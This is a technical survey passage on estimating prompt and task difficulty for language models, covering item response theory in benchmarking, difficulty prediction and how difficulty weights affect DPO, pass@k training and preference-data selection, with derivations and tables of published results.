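Developers of evaluations have used IRT mainly to save work. In *tinyBenchmarks*, an early example, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's accuracy on all of MMLU from 100 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points. They took the results of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and used three quarters of them to fit a version of the two-parameter IRT model that gives each language model several abilities. They then grouped questions with similar parameters and picked one question to represent each group.

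A new model answers only the chosen questions. Its answers are used to estimate its ability, and the formula then predicts its chance of answering each unseen question correctly. Combining these predictions with the observed answers gives an estimate of the full score. The method blends this estimate with a weighted average of the observed answers alone, in case the IRT model fits badly. For the whole leaderboard, 180 questions were enough to estimate performance on about 29,000.

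The method still worked when Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to older models and tested it on newer ones. But they expected larger errors for a model that fails simple questions while solving complicated ones, or after a rapid rise in capabilities, and recommended refitting the parameters regularly.

Hofmann and colleagues go further and choose different questions for each model. They fit the two-parameter model to the results of 102 models and keep the question parameters fixed. When a new model arrives, the procedure asks one question, updates the ability estimate, and picks the next question by its Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow that estimate:

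$$I = a^2\,p(1-p).$$

For a given discrimination, a question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model's chance of success, $p$, is 50%. This information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which also scales the gradient of the success rate in reinforcement learning. So among questions that are otherwise alike, a model can learn most from those that give the most information about its ability.

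The researchers tested the method, Fluid Benchmarking, on saved checkpoints from the pretraining of six models. The table separates the effect of scoring by ability from that of choosing questions adaptively. Rank error is the distance between a checkpoint's estimated rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same capability. Variation is how much the score fluctuates between consecutive checkpoints.

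| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing questions adaptively does the most to reduce variation in the scores. With 500 questions, the advantage in rank error nearly disappears, but the scores still vary only half as much. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking beat random selection on both measures with one fiftieth as many questions.

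It also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in an adaptive set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set. For one model, the number of questions needed to reach a fixed precision rose from about 20 at early checkpoints to more than 80 midway through training. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the procedure to tests of model safety.

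Within evaluation, these experiments come closest to the problem of measuring difficulty during training. The model keeps changing, the question parameters stay fixed, and a few dozen answers are enough to locate the model on the scale. However, Hofmann and colleagues fit a separate scale for each of the six benchmarks because a single scale for all of them gave worse results.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

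IRT can also compare models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect the tests. Ho and colleagues apply this to whole benchmarks, modeling the score of a system with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ as $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$, where the slope $\alpha$ reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap among the rest.

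On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula gives them expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Frontier capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year, although the fit did not use release dates. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model explained 81% of the variance on average.

Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, a difference that a single capability number can't represent. Ho and colleagues also think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is flat, so those scores give little information about where it starts to rise.

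Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks. An index value has no meaning by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. A trainer would need the same kind of conversion for individual prompts, which this scale can't provide because it assigns a single difficulty to each benchmark.

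### Questions that no model has answered

A table of past answers provides no information about a new question, and very little about one that every model failed. Hofmann and colleagues note that the questions none of their 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would soon reach those questions, but the fitted scale could not distinguish between them.

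Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, regards this as a reason to define difficulty without a population. He builds sequence puzzles from a known rule and measures difficulty in bits, by adding the length of the rule's description to the logarithm of the computation needed to run it. This measure had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve models. It needs puzzles with known solutions, so it would not work for an arbitrary mathematics problem. It also still depends on a particular model, because the description's length is calculated from the probabilities that a reference language model assigns to its words.

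Another option is to predict $b$ from the text of the task. Krsteski and Meyer did this for agents, whose attempts at a task can take hours. They fitted Rasch difficulties for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web navigation and mathematics. Then they trained a simple regression to predict a task's difficulty without running any agent on it.

The most useful single group of inputs came from one model's written reasoning about the task. The researchers ran smaller models on that text and measured the models' uncertainty about each next token. They estimate that this takes one twenty-fifth as many tokens as measuring difficulty with ten attempts per task.

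The predictions are modestly accurate. With all inputs combined, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within a benchmark was 0.40 when training included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not. In a related test, the regression put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time, or 60% for a benchmark it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

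The earlier *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties on coding benchmarks from agent and task features. Krsteski and Meyer object to its evaluation metric, the probability that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. This probability can be high just because some agents are much better than others. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, and giving every task its benchmark's average scored 0.806. Even the fitted difficulties scored only 0.937.

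Large prediction errors can help identify problems with a task. One task from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, was far harder for agents than predicted, and an OpenAI audit had found that its description left out necessary information. Another was easier than predicted, and the audit had listed it as likely contaminated, meaning that models had probably seen it in training. Two examples are limited evidence, but they illustrate that a fitted $b$ reflects anything that affects success, including faults in the question. A trainer who selects prompts with a high $b$ would therefore include some faulty ones.

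### Turning difficulty back into a success rate

Krsteski and Meyer suggest using predicted difficulties to order tasks for training. The difficulty $b$ is enough for ordering, but a baseline or a weight function needs a probability. To compute that probability for the current policy, a trainer also has to know the policy's ability on the same scale as $b$.

Estimating $\theta$ is fairly easy. The policy answers a batch of prompts whose difficulties $b$ are known, and the trainer finds the $\theta$ at which the predicted number of correct answers, the sum of $\sigma(\theta - b)$ over the batch, equals the actual number. With one response to each of 512 prompts and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.15, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 0.11. An error of that size changes a predicted success rate of 0.5 by less than 0.03, whereas the pass rate of eight responses to such a prompt has a standard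 error of 0.18. The trainer can then predict the success rate on every prompt with a known $b$, including those the policy has not tried.

Suppose the example prompt, on which the three policies have success rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, has $b = 1$. Each success rate then gives that policy's ability on a shared scale, and the formula predicts how each policy would do on a harder prompt with $b = 3$.

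| Policy | Ability | Success rate at $b = 1$ | Success rate at $b = 3$ | Chance of a mixed group of eight at $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 11% |
| Sampling | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Current | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 77% |

A trainer could leave out the harder prompt at the start and bring it in later, without spending any responses on it in between.

BASIS, which predicts current success rates from reference pass rates, works this way with a population of one model, the reference policy. It takes each prompt's difficulty from that policy's log-odds, and its adjustable $1/\beta$ acts as the gain in ability since the start of training. A wider population helps most with prompts that the reference policy never solves. If stronger models solve some of them, IRT can give those prompts finite difficulties and predict when the policy in training will start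 to solve them, while BASIS keeps predicting a success rate of zero.

But someone would have to run a population of models on the training prompts to estimate their difficulties, because leaderboards cover benchmarks, which trainers try to keep out of their training data. Collecting one response per prompt from each of 100 models would require 1.7 million responses for the prompts in the BASIS experiments, about 1.6 times as many as BASIS drew from its reference policy. The models would also need settings close to those used in training. But developers could then use the same difficulties for any model they later trained on those prompts.

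Like the BASIS correction, a single ability number can't distinguish two prompts with the same $b$ when the policy has learned to solve only one of them. Some online filters address this by using the run's own responses to update the difficulties as well as the ability. The more weight they give to those responses, the closer each difficulty comes to describing the current policy alone.

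## Preference losses, where several policies meet

A DPO run can sample its pairs from one policy, use a second as the reference and train a third. A developer who wants to treat hard prompts differently could define difficulty by the success rate of any of the three, but the sampling policy's success rate has already affected the data before training begins.

### The sampling policy decides which pairs exist

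Suppose the sampling policy writes two responses to a prompt with a checkable answer. They make a usable pair only if one is correct and the other is wrong. If the success rate is $p$, a correct response followed by a wrong one has probability $p(1-p)$, and the reverse order is equally likely, so

$$\Pr[\text{pair}] = 2p(1-p).$$

This $p$ is the success rate of the policy that wrote the responses, regardless of which model the loss later trains. The example prompt has an 18% chance of yielding a pair at the reference policy's success rate of 0.1, and a 48% chance at a success rate of either 0.4 or 0.6.

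The resulting dataset over-represents prompts of medium difficulty. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.05, 84% of the pairs come from the easier half. Sampling more responses reduces this imbalance, but even with eight responses per prompt and one pair from each mixed group, 75% of the pairs come from the easier half.

The way a developer collects pairs also affects the objective. At the start of training, the current policy is identical to the reference, and the DPO update for a pair is $\beta/2$ times $\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)$. If the same policy wrote the responses, multiplying by the chance of a pair gives the average update per prompt:

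$$2p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \beta\,\nabla p.$$

The first step of DPO on two-response pairs is therefore the plain policy gradient multiplied by $\beta$, which weights a gain in success rate equally on every prompt. Sampling until each prompt has exactly one pair removes the factor $2p(1-p)$. The weight on $\nabla p$ is then proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, as in the log-odds objective, although the loss has not changed.

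If another model generated the pairs, that model's success rate determines how many pairs each prompt supplies, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are averages over that model's responses. The update is then no longer a multiple of $\nabla p$ for the policy being trained. A prompt that this policy solves half the time may supply almost no pairs if the other model nearly always solved it.

During training, the loss also weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)])$. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the current policy favours the better response more strongly than the reference did. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.12 once the log-odds of the better response over the worse one have risen by 20. The weight measures progress only on two stored responses, so a policy can separate them almost perfectly and still fail the prompt when it writes a new response.

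### A penalty that depends on the optimal policy

Matrenok and colleagues want to limit sharpening, in which training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but adds few new problems to those it can solve in many attempts. Their framework, KAPPO, adapts existing training methods to maximise pass@k, and @k-DPO is the version for preference pairs. @k-DPO uses the prompt-specific coefficient $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ introduced earlier, which is derived from the slope of pass@k.

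At a success rate of $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its derivative is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. A small gain in success rate therefore raises pass@k by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that gain. Multiplying the ordinary reward by this factor, evaluated at the optimal success rate $p^*$, gives the same solution as maximising pass@k. The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty, so dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by the same factor is equivalent and gives $\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta/(k(1-p^*)^{k-1})$.

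The optimal policy's odds of success are $e^{1/\beta_{\text{eff}}}$ times the reference policy's. Taking logarithms and substituting for $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ leaves one equation for $p^*$:

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p^*)}.$$

For $k$ above 1, the left side falls and the right side rises as $p^*$ increases, so there is exactly one solution. For the example prompt, with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $k = 2$, the left and right sides are 1.00 and 0.66 at $p^* = 0.5$, and 0.60 and 0.91 at $p^* = 0.7$. They are equal at $p^* \approx 0.61$, which gives $\beta_{\text{eff}} \approx 0.38$.

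The table shows what happens if a developer replaces $p^*$ in the formula for $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ with another policy's success rate. The last column gives the success rate that training would reach with each coefficient if it found the exact optimum.

| Success rate used in the formula | Coefficient | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Sampling policy, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
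| Current policy, 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Optimal policy, 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The current policy's rate works here only because training has almost reached the optimum. At the start of the run, it would have given the same coefficient as the reference policy's rate. Another possible mistake is to enter the sampling policy's rate as $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the equation, which gives a coefficient of 0.63.

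A method that recalculates its weights at every step doesn't need $p^*$. The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, where $p$ is the current policy's success rate. Difficulty should therefore be measured under the current policy when the weight changes during training, and under the optimal policy when the coefficient stays fixed. In theory, both approaches lead to the same solution.

Few prompts count as hard under this formula. With $k = 2$, a prompt gets a weaker penalty than $\beta$ only if $p^*$ is below 0.5, which at $\beta = 0.3$ requires a reference success rate below 3.4%. The example prompt has a reference success rate of 10%, so it gets a stronger penalty than $\beta$, and its optimal success rate falls from 0.76 under the ordinary objective to 0.61.

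### The route to the optimum

The derivation of KAPPO determines where training should end, but its coefficient, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, also affects the updates along the way. In DPO, the first update for a pair is proportional to this coefficient. Hard prompts have a smaller coefficient, so they start with smaller updates than easy prompts, whereas the gradient of pass@k gives hard prompts larger updates from the start.

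This effect is extreme at the values used in the @k-DPO experiments, where the base coefficients were between 0.0001 and 0.0005. At $\beta = 0.0002$ and $k = 2$, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.10 to a prompt the reference policy solved once in 30 attempts, and 0.26 to one it solved every time. A prompt it never solved gets $\beta/k$, or 0.0001. If the current policy later solves that prompt, the new pair starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the others. The prompts that pass@k is supposed to favour therefore have almost no effect early in @k-DPO training.

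KAPPO's adaptation of A\*-PO multiplies the reward instead, which reverses the imbalance. At $\beta = 0.0005$, the multiplier is about 0.005 for a prompt with one reference success in 30 and 2 for a prompt with none. Both versions have the same optimum in theory, but a real run stops before reaching it, so they may produce quite different policies from the same measurements.

Both versions share a weakness with other methods that rely on a frozen model, in that they depend heavily on whether the reference policy happened to solve a prompt zero times or once. Using an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1 and $k = 4$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that sampling error gives the estimate of $p^*$ a standard deviation of 0.12 at a reference success rate of 0.1 and 0.03 at 0.5. Their training runs use much smaller values of $\beta$, which make the jump between zero successes and one far larger.

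GRPO needs a further change because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all the rewards share. For tasks with 0-or-1 rewards, Matrenok and colleagues propose applying the multiplier after that division.

### KAPPO in practice

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on MATH: Qwen3-4B-Base and an OLMo-3 7B checkpoint taken before any preference training or reinforcement learning. They measured each prompt's reference success rate with 30 responses, a step they call calibration. In the DPO runs, the model wrote eight responses per prompt during training, and each mixed group supplied one pair.

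The final test was AIME 2026, which took place after both models were released. Standard DPO mainly improved results with few attempts per problem, and @k-DPO with $k = 2$ overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The pattern held for both models and for the A\*-PO version, although AIME has only thirty problems.

These runs do not show how much the adaptation to each prompt contributed. The search for standard DPO's coefficient stopped at 0.05, while the formula gives @k-DPO a coefficient of at least 0.09 on every prompt that the reference solved even once. A stronger penalty on all prompts would keep the model closer to the reference, which could preserve variety without any adaptation. A standard DPO run with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 would test this explanation.

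Matrenok and colleagues also compared the A\*-PO version with PKPO, an earlier method by Walder and Karkhanis that estimates the gradient of pass@k directly from at least $k$ new responses per prompt. The table shows results on the hardest level of MATH problems, which were also used to select the checkpoints. Each cell lists KAPPO's score first.

| Model and training $k$ | pass@1 | pass@k at the training $k$ | pass@16 |
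|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, $k = 2$ | 65.3% / 66.1% | 77.0% / 77.4% | 92.2% / 92.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B, $k = 4$ | 64.5% / 64.3% | 84.4% / 83.9% | 92.5% / 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, $k = 2$ | 57.3% / 59.9% | 70.5% / 70.8% | 89.4% / 88.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, $k = 4$ | 57.2% / 57.9% | 78.6% / 78.7% | 88.3% / 89.2% |

The methods are within half a point of each other on the measure each run was trained to maximise. The largest difference is in pass@1 for Qwen3-4B at $k = 2$, where PKPO leads by 2.6 points.

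KAPPO generated 128,000 responses during training, compared with 256,000 for PKPO at $k = 2$ and 512,000 at $k = 4$. But calibration took another 225,000, so a single KAPPO run at $k = 2$ generated more responses in total than PKPO. Calibration took only about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and does not need to be repeated when $k$ or $\beta$ changes.

KAPPO can also handle partial credit. In programming tasks where the reward was the fraction of tests passed, Matrenok and colleagues replaced each reward with the share of the reference policy's responses whose rewards were no higher. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the starting checkpoint caught up with the model trained at $k = 1$ as the number of attempts grew, while models trained with a larger $k$ kept more of their lead over the checkpoint.

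### Weighting hard problems the other way

An earlier method also gives priority to hard problems, but it raises the DPO coefficient on them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, drew 16 responses per problem from the model they were about to train. If $c$ of the 16 are correct, their default settings multiply the coefficient by approximately

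$$w = 1 + \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{16-c}{c},$$

or by 2 if none are correct. The multiplier is 1.94 for one correct response, 1.44 for two and 1.06 for eight, so it mostly affects problems that the model almost never solves.

A larger coefficient makes the first updates bigger but pulls the final policy closer to the reference. This method therefore favours hard problems early in training, while @k-DPO favours them at the optimum. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the method also uses the dataset's answer as the preferred response, which creates a pair that sampling alone would not produce.

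The benefits were small. Ma and colleagues added the weights to four preference methods on three models. Accuracy on MATH500 rose in eight of the twelve cases, stayed the same in two and fell in two. The largest gain was two percentage points, or ten problems.

### Difficulty without an answer key

Most preference data consist of open-ended requests, which have no answer key and so no success rate. Researchers have tried several substitutes, which differ in both their formulas and the policies they measure.

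For preference losses, the closest equivalent to a success rate is the average score that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to a prompt. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, calculate it from ten responses by the model they are about to train, which at that point is the reference, sampling and current policy. Average scores are comparable between prompts only if the reward model uses the same scale for all of them. Matrenok and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt can make the prompt look easier without changing its optimal policy. Training a reward model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not force that constant to be equal across prompts.

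Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure the difficulty of each pair instead. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset into random halves, trains a copy of the starting model on each half, and records each copy's DPO loss on the half it was not trained on. It does this for three splits and averages the three losses for each pair. Difficulty therefore depends on six trained copies of the same model that the final run will train. The method then discards the pairs with the highest average loss.

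Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine a measure of prompt difficulty with a measure of response-pair difficulty. The reference policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and a separate model, Llama-2-7B, computes each response's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. The spread of these ten values is the prompt's complexity. The paper treats a pair as harder when the gap between GPT-4's quality scores for its two responses is smaller. Prompt complexity correlated with human ratings at 0.68 on 500 prompts. However, it measures how much the responses vary, not their quality, so a request for a poem could rank as complex just because many different poems would satisfy it.

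Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure difficulty with policies from outside the run. DPO training gives each response an implicit reward, $\beta\,s_\theta(y)$, and the implicit reward gap is the better response's reward minus the worse one's. They compute it with a public Llama 3 model that has already had DPO training, using its earlier checkpoint as the reference. They treat pairs with small gaps as hard and train a different model on the hardest 10%.

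The next table compares results on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Source | Model trained | Data used | Ordinary DPO, all data | With the difficulty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
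| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B-SFT | Easiest 50% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Easiest 50% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Easiest 30% | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Easiest 30% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Hardest 10% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All, from easy to hard | 28.6% | 35.1% |

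Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Xiao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues started from the same Tulu checkpoint, yet before any DPO it scored 18.1% in one paper and 2.6% in the other. Xiao and colleagues also built their pairs from responses the model wrote itself, while Qi and colleagues used the responses already in the dataset.

### One formula, opposite advice

Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues give opposite advice based on nearly the same quantity. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward gap. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13, so ranking pairs from lowest to highest loss is the same as ranking them from largest to smallest gap. Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, discards the pairs with small or negative gaps, while Qi and colleagues train only on those pairs. Apart from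 how much data they keep, the two methods differ mainly in which policies they use to compute the gap.

Qi and colleagues justify their choice by noting that DPO gives a pair more weight when its gap is small. But this argument applies to the outside model that computed the gap. The model they train starts out identical to its reference, so its gap is zero on every pair and all pairs begin with the same weight. The argument carries over only if the same pairs are hard for both models. Their ranking also puts pairs with negative gaps first, where the outside model favours the response labelled worse, although they call such gaps undesirable.

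Some of their gain also seems to come from training on less data. Across four datasets and two versions of the win rate, training on the hardest 10% beat training on the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons, while training on a random 10% did so in four. The hardest 10% beat the random 10% by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Their selection also beat their implementation of Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO when both kept 10% of the data. This is a poor test of Selective DPO, because the original method kept half of UltraFeedback and did worse when it kept only the very easiest pairs.

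The evidence for discarding hard pairs is stronger but also has gaps. Gao and colleagues found that high-loss pairs lowered performance for four models on two datasets. To check whether these pairs were mislabelled, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance still fell. This does not rule out labelling errors, because if only a minority of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would create more errors than it fixed. A more convincing test used a reward model to choose which labels to reverse, and this raised the score of ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B only from 15.1% to 15.4%.

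Gao and colleagues chose their 50% cutoff after experiments on the AlpacaEval 2 requests, which may have inflated their scores on that benchmark. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses. But it also improved results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral-7B and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama-3-8B.

The conflict may arise because the two gaps measure different things. A copy trained on half the dataset has a high loss on a pair when what it learned from the rest of the data favors the rejected response. An outside model's small gap shows only that this model is unsure. Gao and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own, so the choice of policy matters even within one method. To settle the question, someone would have to rank the same pairs with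 both kinds of policy and train the same model on each selection.

A small implicit gap can also arise because the two responses are about equally good, or because one is clearly better and the model has not learned to recognise it. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that nearly equal responses make poor training pairs. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model itself and chose pairs by reward score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.2% when the two responses scored two standard deviations above and below the mean reward, but only 34.6% when they scored two and one standard deviations above the mean. The most useful pairs may therefore combine a large difference in quality with a small implicit gap, but selecting by implicit gap alone cannot identify them.

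### When hard prompts help

In the self-play experiments, Xiao and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B on the hardest quarter of prompts and on equally large samples of the rest, which gave win rates of 24.2% and 29.5% respectively. The starting model's win rate was 18.1%, so training on the hard prompts helped, but less than training on the easier ones. Adding the hard prompts to the remaining three quarters slightly lowered the score.

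The gap almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 34.3% with the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% with easier ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to greater capacity. But Tulu 3 8B is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two models differ in later training, not size. Whether a prompt is too hard to be useful seems to depend on what the policy can already do.

Model size may matter as well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5 models on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to noisy win rates, but the trend suggests that a filter tuned on a small model would discard pairs that a larger one could learn from.

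Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts more useful by improving the preferred responses. Choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five did not help. Taking the preferred responses from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct left the win rate about the same in one setting and cut it from 34.4% to 26.1% in another. So low-quality preferred responses are unlikely to be the main problem, though the larger model's responses also differ in style from the policy's own.

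Results on training order also conflict. Xiao and colleagues got a win rate of 33.8% by training from easy to hard prompts, slightly below the 34.4% from random order. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs and that the order of the rest made little difference. Li and colleagues kept all the data and improved on ordinary DPO by ordering it. When they assigned pairs to the same stages at random, the win rate was 27.8%, below ordinary DPO's 28.6%, so the gain came from the order.

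Most of that gain depended on ordering the pairs by how clearly their two responses differed. That ordering alone gave 32.1%, ordering by prompt complexity alone gave 29.3%, and using both gave 35.1%. Li and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with the current one whenever the two had drifted too far apart, which the other two groups did not do. Their method's advantage over ordinary DPO was largest on the most complex prompts with the least clear pairs, at 12.8 points compared with 4.2 on the easiest. Hard examples may therefore be useful when a policy trains on them late and its reference has been updated along the way.

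The goal of training also matters. AlpacaEval 2 scores one answer per request, so it rewards a model for becoming more reliable on what it already does well. Matrenok and colleagues wanted to widen the range of problems that a model can solve in several attempts, and easy prompts contribute little to that. Their tasks also had checkable answers, so even a rare correct solution to a hard mathematics problem could be labelled reliably. On a hard open-ended request, the reward model may have to choose between several poor responses, which makes the label less reliable.

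## When the choice changes what is learned and when it only adds noise

A success rate from the wrong policy can make updates noisier or change the average update. A developer can offset the noise by sampling more responses, but this won't correct the change in the average. Which effect occurs depends on how the method uses the success rate and which policy generated the responses.

### Baselines for fresh responses

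Suppose the current policy has just written a response, and the trainer subtracts a baseline $b$ that does not depend on it. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla p - b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The last expectation is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\pi(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The average update is therefore $\nabla p$ whether the baseline is the reference policy's success rate, a prediction from item response theory or a guess.

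A bad baseline does add noise. The advantage is $1-b$ with probability $p$ and $-b$ with probability $1-p$, so its mean square is

$$p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2 = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

The first term remains even with a perfect baseline, and the second is the squared error of the baseline. For the example prompt, whose current success rate is 0.6, the mean square is 0.24 with a baseline of 0.6, 0.28 with the sampling policy's 0.4, 0.49 with the reference policy's 0.1, and 0.60 with no baseline. If all responses have gradients of about the same length, a trainer who uses the reference policy's rate needs roughly twice as many responses for the same precision as one who uses the current rate. This ratio grows as the current success rate rises. At 0.95, a baseline of 0.1 gives a mean square about 16 times as large as the correct baseline does.

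The least noisy baseline can differ from the current success rate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that the best baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared norm of its response's gradient. Wrong responses are often longer, which tends to give them larger gradients and lower the best baseline. If their squared gradient norms are twice as large on average, the best baseline for the example prompt is 0.43. Using the success rate of 0.6 instead raises the mean squared update by only 12%, so the success rate is a good approximation unless right and wrong responses differ greatly in gradient size.

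A second qualification is that the proof covers the average gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient before taking a step. Decugis and colleagues argue that this matters when the advantages in a group do not sum to zero. Tokens that appear in none of the responses then get a tiny push, down in probability if the sum is positive and up if it is negative, which Adam enlarges to the size of an ordinary step. With a baseline of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.6, the average advantage is +0.5, so training would keep lowering the probability of tokens that the policy has not sampled.

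In their experiments, giving successes more weight made the policy's token choices less varied, and giving failures more weight made them more varied. They expect a model that underestimates success rates to reduce variety in the same way, though they did not test this. A frozen reference policy usually underestimates the current success rate, because training raises that rate. The evidence is indirect because they changed the balance by dividing the advantages of failures by a constant $\delta$, which also changes the weight function to $w(p) = 1-p+p/\delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$, a prompt that the model nearly always solves gets almost twice the weight of one it almost never solves.

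### Weights and filters

Multiplying the advantage by a weight $c$ changes the expected update from $\nabla p$ to $c\,\nabla p$, whatever the baseline. Over many prompts, the average update is the weighted sum of their gradients. Sampling more responses makes the estimate of that sum more precise but does not correct the weights.

A wrong weight can even reverse the direction of training. Suppose two prompts both had a success rate of 0.1 under the reference policy, and one has since reached 0.6 while the other is still at 0.1. Both prompts share the model's parameters, so an update might raise the easier prompt's success rate by 0.02 and lower the harder one's by 0.01. Under the maximum likelihood objective, with $w(p) = 1/p$, the current success rates give weights of 1.67 and 10, and the update changes the objective by about $0.033 - 0.1 = -0.067$. With the reference policy's success rates,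 both weights are 10, and the same update appears to increase the objective by 0.1.

A filter gives each prompt a weight of 0 or 1. If it removes a prompt because of a stale pass rate, sampling more responses to the remaining prompts does not restore the removed prompt's gradient.

Decugis and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on competitive programming with several combinations of weight and baseline. The table shows LiveCodeBench v6 results for three of them. The model scored 15.2% at pass@1 and 52.2% at pass@100 before reinforcement learning.

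| Method | Baseline | Weight on $\nabla p$ | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Group pass rate | 1 | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 1 | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Power, $\alpha = 2$ | Group pass rate | Proportional to $1-p$ | 40.3% | 66.0% |

Giving hard prompts more weight improved both scores, but that run also lasted 50,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for Dr. GRPO. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, has the same objective as Dr. GRPO if the responses come from the current policy, yet it scored eight points lower at pass@1. Noise and Adam could both have contributed to this gap. The runs also allowed responses up to 30 updates old, so the proof above does not fully apply to them.

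### Responses from another policy

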